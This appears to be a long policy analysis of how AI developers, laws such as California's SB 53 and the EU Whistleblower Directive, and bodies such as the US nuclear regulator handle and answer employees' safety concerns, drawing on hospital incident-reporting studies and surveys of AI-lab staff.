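Hospitals are the best place to look for evidence on feedback, because their incident systems are built for frequent use. Staff fill out a form after a wrong dose, a fall or a near miss, and a safety team reviews it. A nurse may file several of these a year and so has repeated chances to learn whether anyone reads them, whereas few office workers make more than one serious report in a career. Hospital incident systems are therefore a fair comparison for routine safety concerns at an AI developer, but a poorer one for an accusation against an executive.

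Healthcare workers in many countries complain about a lack of feedback. In *Medication Errors in Secondary Care Hospitals in Kuwait*, 31% of healthcare professionals said that a lack of feedback after a report discouraged them from reporting, and 30% said the same of long and complicated forms. The study cites earlier work from Saudi Arabia, Australia and the United Kingdom in which doctors and nurses gave the same two reasons, and a Korean survey in which only a third of pharmacists said they had received feedback about their errors. The Kuwaiti figures suggest that a hospital would solve only about half of the problem by responding to every report without also improving its form.

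About 77% of the Kuwaiti staff had not filed a report in the past year, and 31% complained about feedback. Since only 23% had filed a report, at least 8% of the staff complained without having filed one that year. They may have remembered older reports or heard from colleagues that nobody answers. If they heard it from colleagues, an unanswered report discourages more people than the one who wrote it. Staff may also have blamed missing feedback because it sounds better than admitting they were afraid or had not made the effort.

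Interviews show more clearly how a lack of feedback discourages people. A junior doctor in *Policy implementers’ perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines*, a study of South African public hospitals, said there was "not much motivation in filling those in" because junior doctors never learned whether the forms did any good. The hospital discussed some of the cases in a patient safety group, but mostly senior doctors attended, and the lessons did not reach the person who filed the report. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake by presenting the results of an investigation only to its safety committee.

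Nurses interviewed in Indonesia for *A qualitative study of the reasons for low patient safety incident reporting* doubted that managers were committed to giving feedback at all. The paper states that inadequate reporting can "undoubtedly" be attributed to a lack of feedback. Interviews can't support so strong a claim, because they can show that people connect feedback with reporting, and sometimes how, but not how many more reports the hospital would have received if it had given feedback.

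Even the amount of feedback is uncertain. Among the cancer-care staff, 34% agreed that they never hear back after a report and 34% disagreed. Some departments may reply while others don't, or the replies may be so uninformative that half the recipients don't count them.

### Whether feedback changes behaviour

*Practice, perceived barriers and motivating factors to medical-incident reporting*, a study of 158 staff at a Ugandan hospital, found no significant association between the obstacles that staff perceived and whether they reported incidents (p = 0.669, meaning that if there were no real link, one at least as strong as that in the data would arise by chance about two times in three). Among the obstacles, 65% of staff named punishment by the administration, 59% its failure to keep reporters' names confidential, and 54% the lack of a team to manage incidents. If these obstacles were the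 real reasons for not reporting, the staff who perceived the most of them should have reported the least.

The obstacles may still be real. A study of 158 people can easily miss a moderate effect. All of them also worked at the same hospital under the same administration, so the obstacles may have held everyone back about equally, which a comparison within the hospital can't detect. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that the obstacles people cite are the actual causes.

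Knowing how to report doesn't seem to be enough either. In *Awareness of reporting practices and barriers to incident reporting among nurses*, 308 nurses in 15 Jordanian hospitals scored close to the maximum for awareness of the incident system but only 2.23 out of 4 for their own reporting. They named disciplinary action, blame and forgetting as the main barriers. An AI developer could likewise train all its staff to use a hotline and find that they still don't use it.

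The federal surveys allow a rough comparison over time. In 1992, 79% of employees said their agency had not told them their rights if they suffered retaliation for whistleblowing. By 2010, Congress had made such training compulsory, and 55% agreed that their agency had educated them about their rights. Over the same period, the share of witnesses who did not report fell from 40% to 35%, and the share who told their immediate supervisor fell from 36% to 33%. These changes are within or near the survey's margin of error, and much else changed in 18 years. Still, if informing employees of their rights greatly increased reporting, one would expect a larger increase.

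About 74% of employees who had received the training considered the protections adequate, compared with 14% of those who said their agency had not educated them. The training may not have caused this difference, because an agency that trains its staff well is probably also better run, and an employee who already distrusts the agency may be more likely to say that its training was worthless. The same problem affects every study that finds good feedback and frequent reporting in the same hospital, since that hospital may also have more staff, gentler managers and shorter forms.

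None of these surveys and interviews compared reporters who received an answer with otherwise similar reporters who did not. A large organisation could do so in a randomised trial by sending half its reporters the usual closing message and the other half an explanation of what the investigator checked and found, then counting how many in each group report again within two years.

The difficulty is finding enough reporters. Suppose 40% of people who get the usual message would report again, and an explanation would raise this to 55%, which would be a large effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the conventional level of significance, the organisation would need about 170 reporters in each group. A hospital chain could manage that, but a single AI developer probably does not receive safety concerns from 340 different people in a reasonable time, so several developers would have to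 pool their cases.

A cheaper study would show each employee a fictional account of a report, with one of several endings, and ask whether they would report in the same situation. This would isolate the effect of the ending, but only on what employees say they would do.

### Whether busy channels help companies

If feedback brings in more reports, a developer may still ask whether it should want them. The largest study of that question is by the accounting researchers Stubben and Welch (2020). According to AIWI's summary, they analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies and found that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. They measured what happened to companies, whereas most research on silence relies on what employees say.

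One objection is that companies with a better culture may have both more reports and less trouble. Suppose two companies throw away every report unread. One has decent managers and staff who follow the rules, so people feel free to use the hotline and there is little to sue over. The other has managers who bully staff and cut corners, so nobody calls the hotline and there are many lawsuits. Across these two companies, more reports would go with fewer lawsuits, even though no report prevented one.

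Another bias also works in the opposite direction. A company where more goes wrong gives its staff more to report and regulators more to punish, which should make reports and fines rise together. Stubben and Welch instead found that companies with more reports had fewer fines. Whatever links frequent reporting to less trouble must therefore be strong enough to outweigh this bias. That makes the result harder to dismiss, but it does not show whether the reports or the company's culture reduced the trouble. A stronger study would follow companies that a new law required to open a reporting channel, and compare them with similar companies the law did not cover.

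AIWI also cites a survey of more than 1,200 companies by EQS, which sells reporting software and so has a commercial interest in the results. Of the companies that had lost money through misconduct, a third said they had uncovered more than 80% of the damage through their reporting channels. But a company can only count the damage it has found. If its channel reveals nine small frauds and a much larger one goes unnoticed, the channel will seem to have uncovered all the damage.

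Even if Stubben and Welch's findings were causal, they would leave two gaps for an AI developer. Stubben and Welch measure the volume of reports, which does not show whether companies answered them. Fines and lawsuits are also a poor measure of success when many of the risks that worry staff come from legal conduct. If the engineer's report stops the release of a model that would have helped someone build a weapon, the number of lawsuits does not fall, because there would have been no lawsuit before the harm occurred.

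The case for responding to people who report concerns therefore depends on responses bringing in more or better reports, and on those reports preventing harm. There is decent evidence that people say the first happens, and that the second is at least consistent with the record of American companies. Nobody has studied both in the same organisation.

### What staff at AI developers have told researchers

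AIWI has surveyed employees of the companies that build the most capable models. Its founder, Karl Koch, described the survey in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a podcast interview recorded soon after the "Publish Your Policies" campaign began in 2025. AIWI shared a separate link for each company through its own network, then publicly asked for responses. It did not collect names.

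According to Koch, 55% of respondents worked at a company that says it has a whistleblowing policy but did not know that the policy existed. The vast majority had received no training on it, and more than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. About half had little confidence in their ability to judge whether something was a serious risk, and one respondent worried about turning minor issues into major crises. The respondents build or study AI models for a living, so a lack of expertise alone does not explain this doubt, which federal employees also had.

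Every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand a concern and act on it. Ganz and Koch repeat this result in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*. Someone with this view would also see an outside report as futile, so the internal channel matters more, and they are more likely to stay silent if that channel fails. The respondents may have been right about California at the time. Ganz and Koch write that the state's government had almost no AI expertise, though its attorney general had announced plans to hire an expert.

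Koch reports all these percentages without saying how many people they are based on, as do Ganz and Koch. Sample size matters a great deal when a result is unanimous. If 10 people chosen at random all lack confidence, up to 26% of their colleagues could still have it, by the usual 95% standard. With 100 people, the limit falls to 3%. AIWI also did not choose people at random. Koch puts the core group of insiders at a few thousand worldwide, and those who answer a whistleblowing charity's survey are surely unusual among them.

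The selection affects some answers more than others. People in AIWI's network probably distrust their employers more than average, so the survey may exaggerate distrust. But they should also know more than average about reporting channels. If more than half of them had never heard of their company's policy, their less interested colleagues were probably no better informed. This makes the finding about awareness the most credible in the survey, though it may be out of date. When Koch gave these figures, OpenAI had already published a policy, but Anthropic had not.

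In comments AIWI has published, one respondent expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". Another knew little about the company's procedures and found it uncomfortable to ask. That discomfort may be reasonable, since at least one former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned when someone took training on internal whistleblowing. If asking about the channel marks an employee as a potential reporter, a company can run a fair process for years without its staff finding out. Employees can at least read a policy unobserved if it is on a public website.

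These comments show that some people at AI developers think reporting is futile and some are afraid to report, but not how common either is. The figures do not show how many respondents had ever made a report, whether they got an answer, or whether they would report again. So nobody has measured the effect of feedback inside AI developers.

The developers could supply some of the missing evidence, but they publish almost nothing about how their channels perform. Koch knew of none that regularly told even its own staff how many cases it had received and closed. AIWI says in its post *Call on AI companies* that conversations with staff gave it an "okay" impression of one unnamed developer's system. AIWI noted in December 2025 that Anthropic had informally shared some information on how much its staff use its channel, in a review of its safety framework with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

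AIWI has since designed a more careful survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. The survey is open to staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers the concerns people might raise, the barriers to raising them, how concerns are evaluated and which channels exist. It also includes trivial questions that only industry insiders could answer, to screen out impostors. AIWI plans to publish a report.

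The new survey should show more clearly why people at these companies stay silent. It is less suited to showing whether answering reports affects willingness to report, because all questions are optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, and AIWI has promised not to compare or rank companies. AIWI could still get useful evidence by asking people who have made a report whether they received an explanation and whether they would report again. The developers could check whether people who received an answer did report again, since their case files already record whom they answered and which named reporters made another report.

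## Which concerns trigger a duty to respond

Staff at AI developers often raise doubts about their company's models, and colleagues settle most of them on the spot. A company can't open a case for every doubt, so it needs a rule for which ones it must act on. OpenAI's response depends mainly on whether somebody may have broken a law or deliberately broken a company policy. Anthropic's depends on whether the company may have departed from one particular document. Under California's law, the response depends on who is reporting and how much harm the model could do. The same report from the engineer who found the missing test could therefore lead to a full investigation, a lighter review or no response.

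### OpenAI's two tracks

Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026, apparently the latest version), a credible allegation that someone broke a law or a company policy goes to an investigation team, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security. The investigator gathers documents, interviews people and tries to establish whether a violation occurred, then agrees the outcome and any discipline with a manager. If a report is too vague, OpenAI may not investigate it further.

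OpenAI handles safety concerns through a separate process. It defines them as any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, third parties or society. When someone escalates one, the Compliance team consults subject-matter experts to determine whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. The team may conclude that the appropriate people are already handling the concern. Otherwise, it can take the concern to senior leadership, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

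Compliance could treat the engineer's account of the missing test as a report of misconduct or of a safety concern. A breach of OpenAI's own AI safety policies counts as misconduct only if it was intentional. But OpenAI's examples of safety concerns include gaps in launch processes and noncompliance with its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Whether the engineer is reporting misconduct therefore depends on the director's intent, which the engineer has no way of knowing. In the example, the investigator had to read the logs and interview the launch team before learning that the director knew about the problem. If Compliance had treated the report as a safety concern, perhaps nobody would have interviewed the team.

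The safety review could also produce a perverse result. The director had the authority to approve the launch and knew that the team had tested an earlier version rather than the released one. Under OpenAI's wording, a lenient reviewer might close the case because the right person had made the decision with the relevant facts. The wording would also allow a stricter reviewer to find that nobody has sufficient information about a model without its test result. Under the lenient reading, the same knowledge that makes the launch misconduct would help it pass the safety review. An honest director who believed that the team had tested the released version would do worse, because that director would have relied on false information.

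OpenAI treats any violation of law as misconduct, whether or not it was intentional. If OpenAI had promised the test in the framework it publishes under California's SB 53, even an innocent lapse would break the law and so belong on the misconduct track. But OpenAI also lists noncompliance with its framework as a safety concern, and its policy has no rule for moving a report from one track to the other. Compliance oversees both tracks, so it could send every possible breach of the framework to an investigator first.

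The lighter review makes more sense when nobody has done anything wrong. Suppose two researchers disagree about whether a model is dangerously persuasive. Looking for someone to blame would waste everyone's time and make the researchers defensive. It is still worth checking that someone with authority has heard about the dispute and seen the evidence, because bad news often fails to reach senior staff in a large organisation.

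However, this kind of check can't catch a bad decision by a well-informed person. OpenAI asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether it was made with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate, but its stated goal for the review covers only who made the decision and what information they had. A reviewer who also had to assess the reasoning would give the engineer a more useful answer, though the review would take longer and need more expertise.

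### Anthropic's line between asking and reporting

Anthropic (2026) updated its policy on breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, releasing the new version to staff in February and to the public on 24 March. The update added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about a possible breach. An informal conversation does not trigger an investigation unless someone files a report.

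Once someone reports noncompliance, the duty to respond is fairly strong. In the latest edition of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic promises to investigate such reports promptly, take proportional corrective action if they are substantiated, and document its findings. This applies to both deliberate and accidental breaches, so an engineer who reported that a director had skipped a required test would get an investigation either way.

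The informal route has advantages. The engineer could ask whether the policy requires a test of the exact version that the company releases. If the answer is no, she has settled the question in a few minutes without accusing anyone. In terms of the earlier model, an informal question reduces the effort of speaking up and the risk of retaliation, so people will raise doubts that they would not put in a formal report.

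An informal question creates a problem when the answer is yes. Someone at the company then knows about a probable breach, but the company has no duty to investigate until the engineer writes it up, and she may think she has already reported it. Anthropic also updates its board every quarter on reports of potential noncompliance. If these updates leave out informal questions, a quarter in which ten worrying conversations led to no reports would look to the board like one in which nobody raised a concern.

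A conversation that a company calls an inquiry may still count as a report in court. California's general protection for employees who report suspected violations covers reports to a superior or to a colleague with authority to investigate, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI. A court would probably care more about what the employee disclosed than about what the company called the conversation.

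OpenAI puts more of the burden on the listener by expecting managers to escalate issues promptly. A developer could combine the two approaches. Staff could still ask questions informally, but anyone who learned of a likely breach this way would have to report it, leaving out the name of the employee who asked if that employee wished. Some employees would then ask fewer questions, because a conversation they thought was harmless could start an investigation. The developer could reduce this effect by telling employees about the rule before they ask.

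### What counts as a breach

A duty to investigate breaches of a safety framework covers only what the framework requires. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its framework to separate what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations alone. It also describes the targets in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate plan for safety work, as public goals rather than hard commitments. An employee who reported that the company had missed one of these goals would probably not be reporting noncompliance.

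The framework also leaves room for judgement about tests. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will show whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. It relies instead on a published argument about the risks, called a Risk Report. An engineer at Anthropic might therefore find no rule that requires the missing test. She would have a stronger case if the Risk Report described the test as though the team had run it on the released model.

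If only noncompliance triggers a duty to respond, the duty treats trivial lapses the same as more serious ones and does not cover a dangerous decision that no rule forbids. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its compliance with the first edition of its framework and found that it had completed a round of evaluations three days late and that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability. Anthropic judged the risk to be minimal in both cases. The delay was trivial, but leaving out those techniques could have made a model look safer than it was.

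Anthropic responded to the late evaluations partly by extending the interval between them from three months to six. That may have been sensible, but it shows that a company can make a reportable breach acceptable by editing its own document. Anthropic issued five editions of its framework between February and July 2026, so an employee also has to work out which one applied at launch.

Anthropic says it handles SB 53's requirements in compliance frameworks separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. If one of those frameworks required a test that the Responsible Scaling Policy didn't, skipping the test would break the law without breaching that policy. Anthropic had not published its policies on violations of law when AIWI reviewed the original reporting policy, so an outsider can't tell whether the promise to investigate promptly covers a report about the skipped test.

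### Who can use California's channel

SB 53 applies to *frontier developers*, companies that have trained, or started to train, an AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A *large frontier developer* also has more than $500 million in annual revenue. Only large frontier developers have to provide the anonymous internal channel.

According to LawAI, a covered employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that her information shows one of two things. The first is that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules, which include the duty to follow its own published framework. The second is that what the developer is doing creates a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. (She needs reasonable cause, which is a stricter standard, for protection from retaliation.)

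The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in a particular way:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a human committed it, without meaningful human oversight;
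- by evading the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude some serious dangers. LawAI points out that a cyberattack doesn't count if a human directs the model to carry it out, however large the attack. Harm that builds up over many separate incidents may not count either. And because the law sets a minimum size for the harm, it can cover a smaller expected harm while excluding a larger one. Suppose one model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping someone kill 10,000 people with a biological weapon, while another is certain to cause 40 deaths. The expected toll is 10 deaths for the first and 40 for the second. But only the first could count as a catastrophic risk, and only if a court considers a one-in-a-thousand chance "material".

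The engineer would do better to report a breach than a danger. To report a danger, she has to believe that it is specific and substantial, and a missing result gives her little basis for that because it leaves unknown whether the model can help to make a weapon. She can report a breach using only the published framework and the records of the launch. A developer that publishes vaguer promises therefore makes California's channel less useful to its staff.

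She must also be a covered employee. LawAI finds it unclear who that includes, because it depends on what counts as responsibility for critical safety incidents. Covered employees could be only the few people who assess catastrophic risks, or they could include everyone who works on information security, since one kind of critical safety incident is unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to injury or loss of property.

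LawAI believes all employees can most likely use the channel to report violations of law, but it is not yet clear whether developers will give them access. The restriction could also weaken anonymity. If only 30 of a company's 1,000 employees can use the channel, anyone trying to identify a reporter has only 30 people to consider, and the law does not expressly forbid the company from trying.

Neither SB 53 nor California's general whistleblower law covers contractors. This is a serious gap because developers often hire contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). LawAI thinks people who work full-time for one developer on long contracts could argue in court that they are really employees. Outside evaluation companies get no protection. If the engineer worked for one of them and noticed that the developer had never asked for the biological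 test, she would have no right to use the channel.

Company policies cover more people. OpenAI's includes contractors and interns, although it tells contract staff to report first to their own employer unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. According to AIWI, Anthropic's original policy also appeared to be open to research partners and evaluation organisations.

### Which developers the law covers

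As of 26 January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. Others may qualify, because developers usually keep their training figures secret. Google and Meta easily exceed the revenue threshold, so whether the law covers them depends on how much computing power they used to train their largest models.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released this year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

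SB 53 may still cover Anthropic. "Most" suggests that at least one model may have used more, and one is enough. An unreleased model, or one still in training, would also count. Anthropic's reference to separate compliance frameworks suggests that it is acting as though the law applies to it. Once a company qualifies, smaller models may matter too, since LawAI's account of catastrophic risk refers to any *foundation model* (a general-purpose model) that a frontier developer builds or uses.

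The disclosure shows that computing power is a poor guide to which companies should have a reporting channel. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made a similar point about regulation in general. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report, he said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs can miss capable models and that Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June. He expected that the lower threshold might cover more of Anthropic's models than of most other developers'.

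Before the engineer uses the channel, she needs to know whether her employer is required to run one, and that may depend on a number that only a few colleagues know. A developer could settle this by telling its staff whether it considers itself a large frontier developer, without revealing the number.

### The missing test under each regime

The table shows what would follow from three versions of the engineer's discovery, assuming that she is a covered employee and that her employer is the company named or, for SB 53, a large frontier developer.

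| What happened | OpenAI's policy | Anthropic's policy | SB 53 channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework required the test and a director knowingly skipped it | Investigation | Investigation, if the Responsible Scaling Policy required the test | She can report a breach |
| The framework required the test and the team tested the wrong version by mistake | Safety review, or an investigation if the lapse broke the law | Investigation, on the same condition | She can report a breach |
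| No rule required the test, but she thinks it was reckless to launch without it | Safety review | No duty to investigate | She can report only a specific and substantial catastrophic danger |

A developer that receives a report through the SB 53 channel must send monthly updates to the person who made it, and must tell its board about reports and its responses every quarter. Its other duties are less clear. The law requires a "reasonable" internal process, and LawAI criticises the law for not explaining what "reasonable" means.

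The table also assumes that someone already knows which row applies. In practice the company learns this by investigating the report, so it should not base the depth of its investigation on the reporter's first description. A short preliminary check of which documents required the test, and who knew it was missing, would put most reports in the right row. The third row would still be the weakest, and it matters most for new dangers that no rule covers.

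### How the nuclear regulator handles disagreement

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a formal process for staff who think the agency has made a mistake even though no one has broken a rule. The NRC (2015) defines a *differing professional opinion* as a "conscientious expression" of a judgement that differs from an established staff view, agency practice, management decision or policy position. It may concern technical, legal or policy issues, and both employees and contractors can submit one.

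The NRC expects staff to talk to their supervisor first and believes that informal discussion should resolve most disagreements. If it doesn't, an employee can file a *non-concurrence*, a formal objection to a position that is still in a draft document. The NRC tells its staff that the differing professional opinion is for positions the agency has already settled.

The employee submits the opinion in writing, and the agency appoints a panel to review it. *NRC’s Decision Making*, a blog post by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that follows nuclear safety, describes how this worked in a dispute over a nuclear plant owner's requests, which the agency had approved. The panel must have at least three members, and the employee can nominate one of them, which the group drily notes keeps sympathisers from forming a majority.

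The panel reports its findings and conclusions to a senior manager, who makes the decision. In that case, the panel reported on 5 June 2017, the manager decided on 28 June, and the agency published the opinions, the panel's report and the decision on 21 July.

An employee who disagrees with the decision can appeal. In a 2008 case about how the NRC planned to close a long-running safety issue, the employee received a decision on 27 May 2009 and appealed on 23 June, according to the NRC's list of documents. The decision came 204 days after a memo about the review panel. The NRC (1999) rules, revised in 2004, allowed 120 days, with extensions for complex cases.

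OpenAI's safety reviewers consider whether the right people decided with enough information, while the NRC's panel considers the disputed issue itself and has to put its conclusions in writing. If the engineer thought that launching without the biological test was reckless, a panel like the NRC's would have to say whether it agreed.

### What staff make of it

The evidence on how NRC staff rate the process is indirect. The NRC reviewed its procedures for disagreement using a set of concerns and suggestions about them, and says it designed its recommendations to eliminate or greatly reduce the most important and most common concerns. A list of complaints helps identify what needs fixing but doesn't measure what share of users were satisfied. People who lost their case are also more likely to complain, whether or not the process was fair.

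Later changes suggest that slowness was among the main problems. In July 2023 the NRC (2023) set new goals for timeliness and introduced a rapid resolution process. It also allowed more of its senior staff to chair panels and make decisions, which should reduce the wait for someone to be available. Two years later, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that promotes advanced reactors, still recommended making the process faster and improving communication within it. The think tank wants a faster regulator, so its recommendation is not evidence that employees feel ignored.

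A better test would be to ask everyone who submitted an opinion whether the decision answered their argument and whether they would use the process again. The most informative answers would come from people who lost. If many of them said yes to both questions, the written reasons probably helped.

### Would it suit an AI developer?

Speed is the most obvious difficulty. A reactor runs for decades, so a decision that takes seven months can still be useful, but an AI developer may have replaced the model by then.

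Suppose there is a 2% chance that the missing test would reveal a weakness serious enough to stop the release. A two-day delay to run the test is worthwhile if the harm from releasing a flawed model is at least 50 times the loss from the delay. If the developer had to wait 204 days for a panel, and each day of delay caused the same loss, the harm would have to be at least 5,100 times the loss from a two-day delay. Managers would almost always launch before the panel reported, and its report might come after the damage had been done.

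A developer should therefore copy the non-concurrence for launches and keep panels for questions that apply beyond any one model. The engineer could attach a written objection to the launch approval document, and the director would have to answer it in writing before signing, which might take an hour. A panel would be better suited to judging whether the company's biological tests are good enough in general, and could take a month to do so. That seems achievable, since Anthropic plans to ask outside reviewers to comment on an entire Risk Report within 30 days, though it calls the practice an experiment.

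Some objections can't wait a month, even if they concern general practice. The NRC's older rules provided for action on opinions that appeared to have immediate significance for public health or safety. A developer could likewise give one senior person a day or two to decide whether to hold back or restrict a model while the panel works. In many cases, running the test would be even quicker.

The number of disputes is probably less of a problem than it looks. The NRC employs several thousand people, but judging by the scale of one of its charts, they filed no more than 25 non-concurrences in any year from 2007 to 2019. If an AI developer received 20 disputes a year that needed a panel, and each took three people 40 hours apiece, the work would total 2,400 hours, or a little more than one full-time job. With 200 disputes, the developer would need about 13 full-time experts, which few safety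 teams could spare.

The number at the NRC may be low because informal discussion resolves nearly everything, as the agency hopes, or because staff find the formal process too slow and tiring to bother with. AI researchers also disagree about risk more often than nuclear engineers do, because they have far less experience of failures to draw on. A developer could limit the workload by requiring an informal discussion first and by matching the response to the stakes. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance recommends that the NRC continue to scale its responses to the safety significance of each issue and create more ways to resolve disputes without escalating them.

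A developer could not publish the whole file, as the NRC does, because a panel's report on a biological test might describe exactly how to get dangerous information out of a model. But the developer could still circulate the report internally. Anthropic already commits to sharing unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and minimally redacted ones with all staff who have regular clearance. If the same people could read panel reports, they could judge whether a manager had overruled a panel for good reasons, and other engineers would learn that objections get answers.

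The process is much less useful to someone who is afraid. The engineer would have to discuss her view with her supervisor, put it in writing and perhaps nominate a panel member, all of which would be hard to do anonymously. A senior manager would make the final decision, and at an AI developer that manager may also be responsible for the launch date. An engineer who thinks that her company's testing standards are too low could use the process if she is on good terms with her managers. If she suspects that a director is hiding something, she needs an investigator and a channel that keeps her identity confidential.

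## What the reporter must be told, and when

The engineer who reported the missing test will want to know whether the company received her report, how it is responding and what it found. She may not get all three answers, because laws and developers' policies cover only some of them.

The duty to reply comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in California and from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), the EU Whistleblower Directive, in Europe. Each member state puts the directive into effect through its own law. OpenAI and Anthropic have added their own promises. The table shows the minimum a reporter can expect under each of these if the report falls within its scope.

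| Rule | Acknowledgement | Update | Final answer | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No duty | Monthly, on the status of the investigation and actions taken | No separate duty | No stated duty |
| EU directive, reports to a company | Within 7 days | Within three months of the acknowledgement, on action planned or taken | Only in the recitals | Yes, for the action |
| EU directive, reports to a public authority | Within 7 days, with exceptions | Within three months, or six in justified cases | Yes | Yes, for the action |
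| OpenAI, misconduct | Target of 2 business days | Within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances | Yes, as openly as privacy and legal duties allow | No promise |
| OpenAI, safety concerns | No promise | Follow-up, with no date | Notice that the review has ended | No promise |
| Anthropic, breaches of its safety framework | No promise | No promise | No promise | No promise |

The recitals are the numbered explanations that come before the directive's articles. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital does not create a duty by itself.

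### The acknowledgement

A covered employee in California could wait a month for the first sign that anyone has read her report, since SB 53 requires monthly updates but no acknowledgement. The law sets shorter deadlines for telling the state about dangers. A developer that discovers a critical safety incident has 15 days to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. If an employee's report revealed such an incident, the company would have to tell the state before it had to tell her anything. (The missing test is not an incident of this kind, because it has not yet led to any harm.) A developer therefore has to read its reports within days anyway, and acknowledging them at the same time adds almost no work.

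None of the rules in the table requires an acknowledgement to do more than confirm receipt, which software can do within seconds. An automatic message shows the engineer that her report arrived, but not that anybody understood it. She wrote that she could find no test result. A hurried reader might record this as an accusation that the team never ran the test, and an investigator who then found the test of the earlier version would close the case as disproved. If a person sends her a two-sentence summary of her concern within a few days, she can correct any misunderstanding before the company investigates the wrong question.

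The same message should name the person handling the case, so that the reporter can object if that person approved the launch. It should also explain how to add evidence and give the date of the next message. She needs to know the limits of confidentiality before she answers questions that could identify her. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Management of Allegations* (2024) lists several grounds on which the agency may reveal who made an allegation, including a court order and the needs of an investigation into wrongdoing.

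Deadlines also need a starting point. The directive's seven days run from the company's receipt of the report, but if the engineer first mentions the missing test to her manager over lunch, the two of them may disagree about whether she made a report. The manager can settle this by asking her whether she wants the company to treat it as one. If she does, the seven days should start that day, even if the manager tells the compliance team later.

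Another message would be useful soon afterwards, once the company has decided how to handle the report. ISO 37002, the international standard for internal whistleblowing systems, divides the handling of a report into four stages: receiving it, assessing it, addressing it and concluding the case. Its guidelines are voluntary, and organisations can adapt them to their circumstances. At the assessment stage, OpenAI would decide whether the engineer has reported misconduct or a safety concern, which determines how much it promises to tell her later. It should tell her what it decided, and why, while she can still challenge the decision.

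Wim Vandekerckhove, the academic who led the drafting of ISO 37002, was one of the experts who worked on AIWI's critique of OpenAI's 2024 policy. AIWI objected to OpenAI's discretion over feedback to reporters. OpenAI's 2026 policy reduced that discretion for reports of misconduct, but much less for safety concerns.

### Monthly updates under SB 53

SB 53 sets the most demanding schedule of any rule in the table. Section 1107.1(e)(1) of California's Labor Code, which SB 53 added, requires a large developer's anonymous reporting process to include "a monthly update to the person who made the disclosure". The update must cover the status of the investigation and the actions the developer has taken in response.

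The process must accept anonymous reports and send updates to the people who made them, so the developer in effect needs a two-way anonymous channel. The developer can post updates there every month, even if the reporter never logs in to read them.

The duty to send updates applies to reports made through this process. If the engineer tells only her manager, SB 53 still protects her from retaliation, because it covers reports to a person with authority over her, but she has no clear right to a monthly update. A developer should fix this by moving such reports into the process, with the reporter's agreement.

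The section states no duty to give reasons. The reply "We have finished investigating and have taken no action" gives both the status and the actions, so it arguably satisfies the law in full. But the engineer cannot tell from it whether she was mistaken or ignored, and in the earlier model a reply of that kind was enough to make her stop reporting. She could argue, perhaps correctly, that a process that never explains anything is not the "reasonable" process the law requires. However, the law does not define "reasonable", and few people would want to sue their employer to find out what it means.

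It is also unclear when the updates may stop. The safer reading is that they continue until the company has finished acting on the report, which may be after the investigation closes. If the company closes the engineer's case in April and spends May checking older launches for the same gap, that check is an action in response to her report. But SB 53 requires updates only on actions the developer has already taken, so she might not hear of the planned check until it is over.

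A developer that chooses to explain itself has to be truthful about its safety framework. SB 53 prohibits a large developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with the framework, and the wording does not limit this to public statements. The prohibition would apparently cover a message telling the engineer that the team had tested the released model when the company knew it had not. The law exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, so an honest mistake by the investigator would usually not violate it.

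### Feedback with reasons in Europe

Under the directive, a company with 50 or more workers must give the reporter feedback within a reasonable time, and no later than three months after acknowledging the report. If the company doesn't send an acknowledgement within the required seven days, the three months start when those seven days end, so skipping the acknowledgement gives it at most one extra week.

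Article 5 defines feedback as information on the action the company plans or has taken, and "on the grounds for such follow-up". The engineer is therefore entitled to hear about the company's plans and, unlike under SB 53, its reasons. But those reasons concern what the company decided to do, and need not include what it found. A company could tell her that it closed the case for lack of evidence without saying what evidence it had looked at. Under recital 57, closing a case for lack of evidence is an example of follow-up, and feedback might "possibly" include the findings of an internal enquiry.

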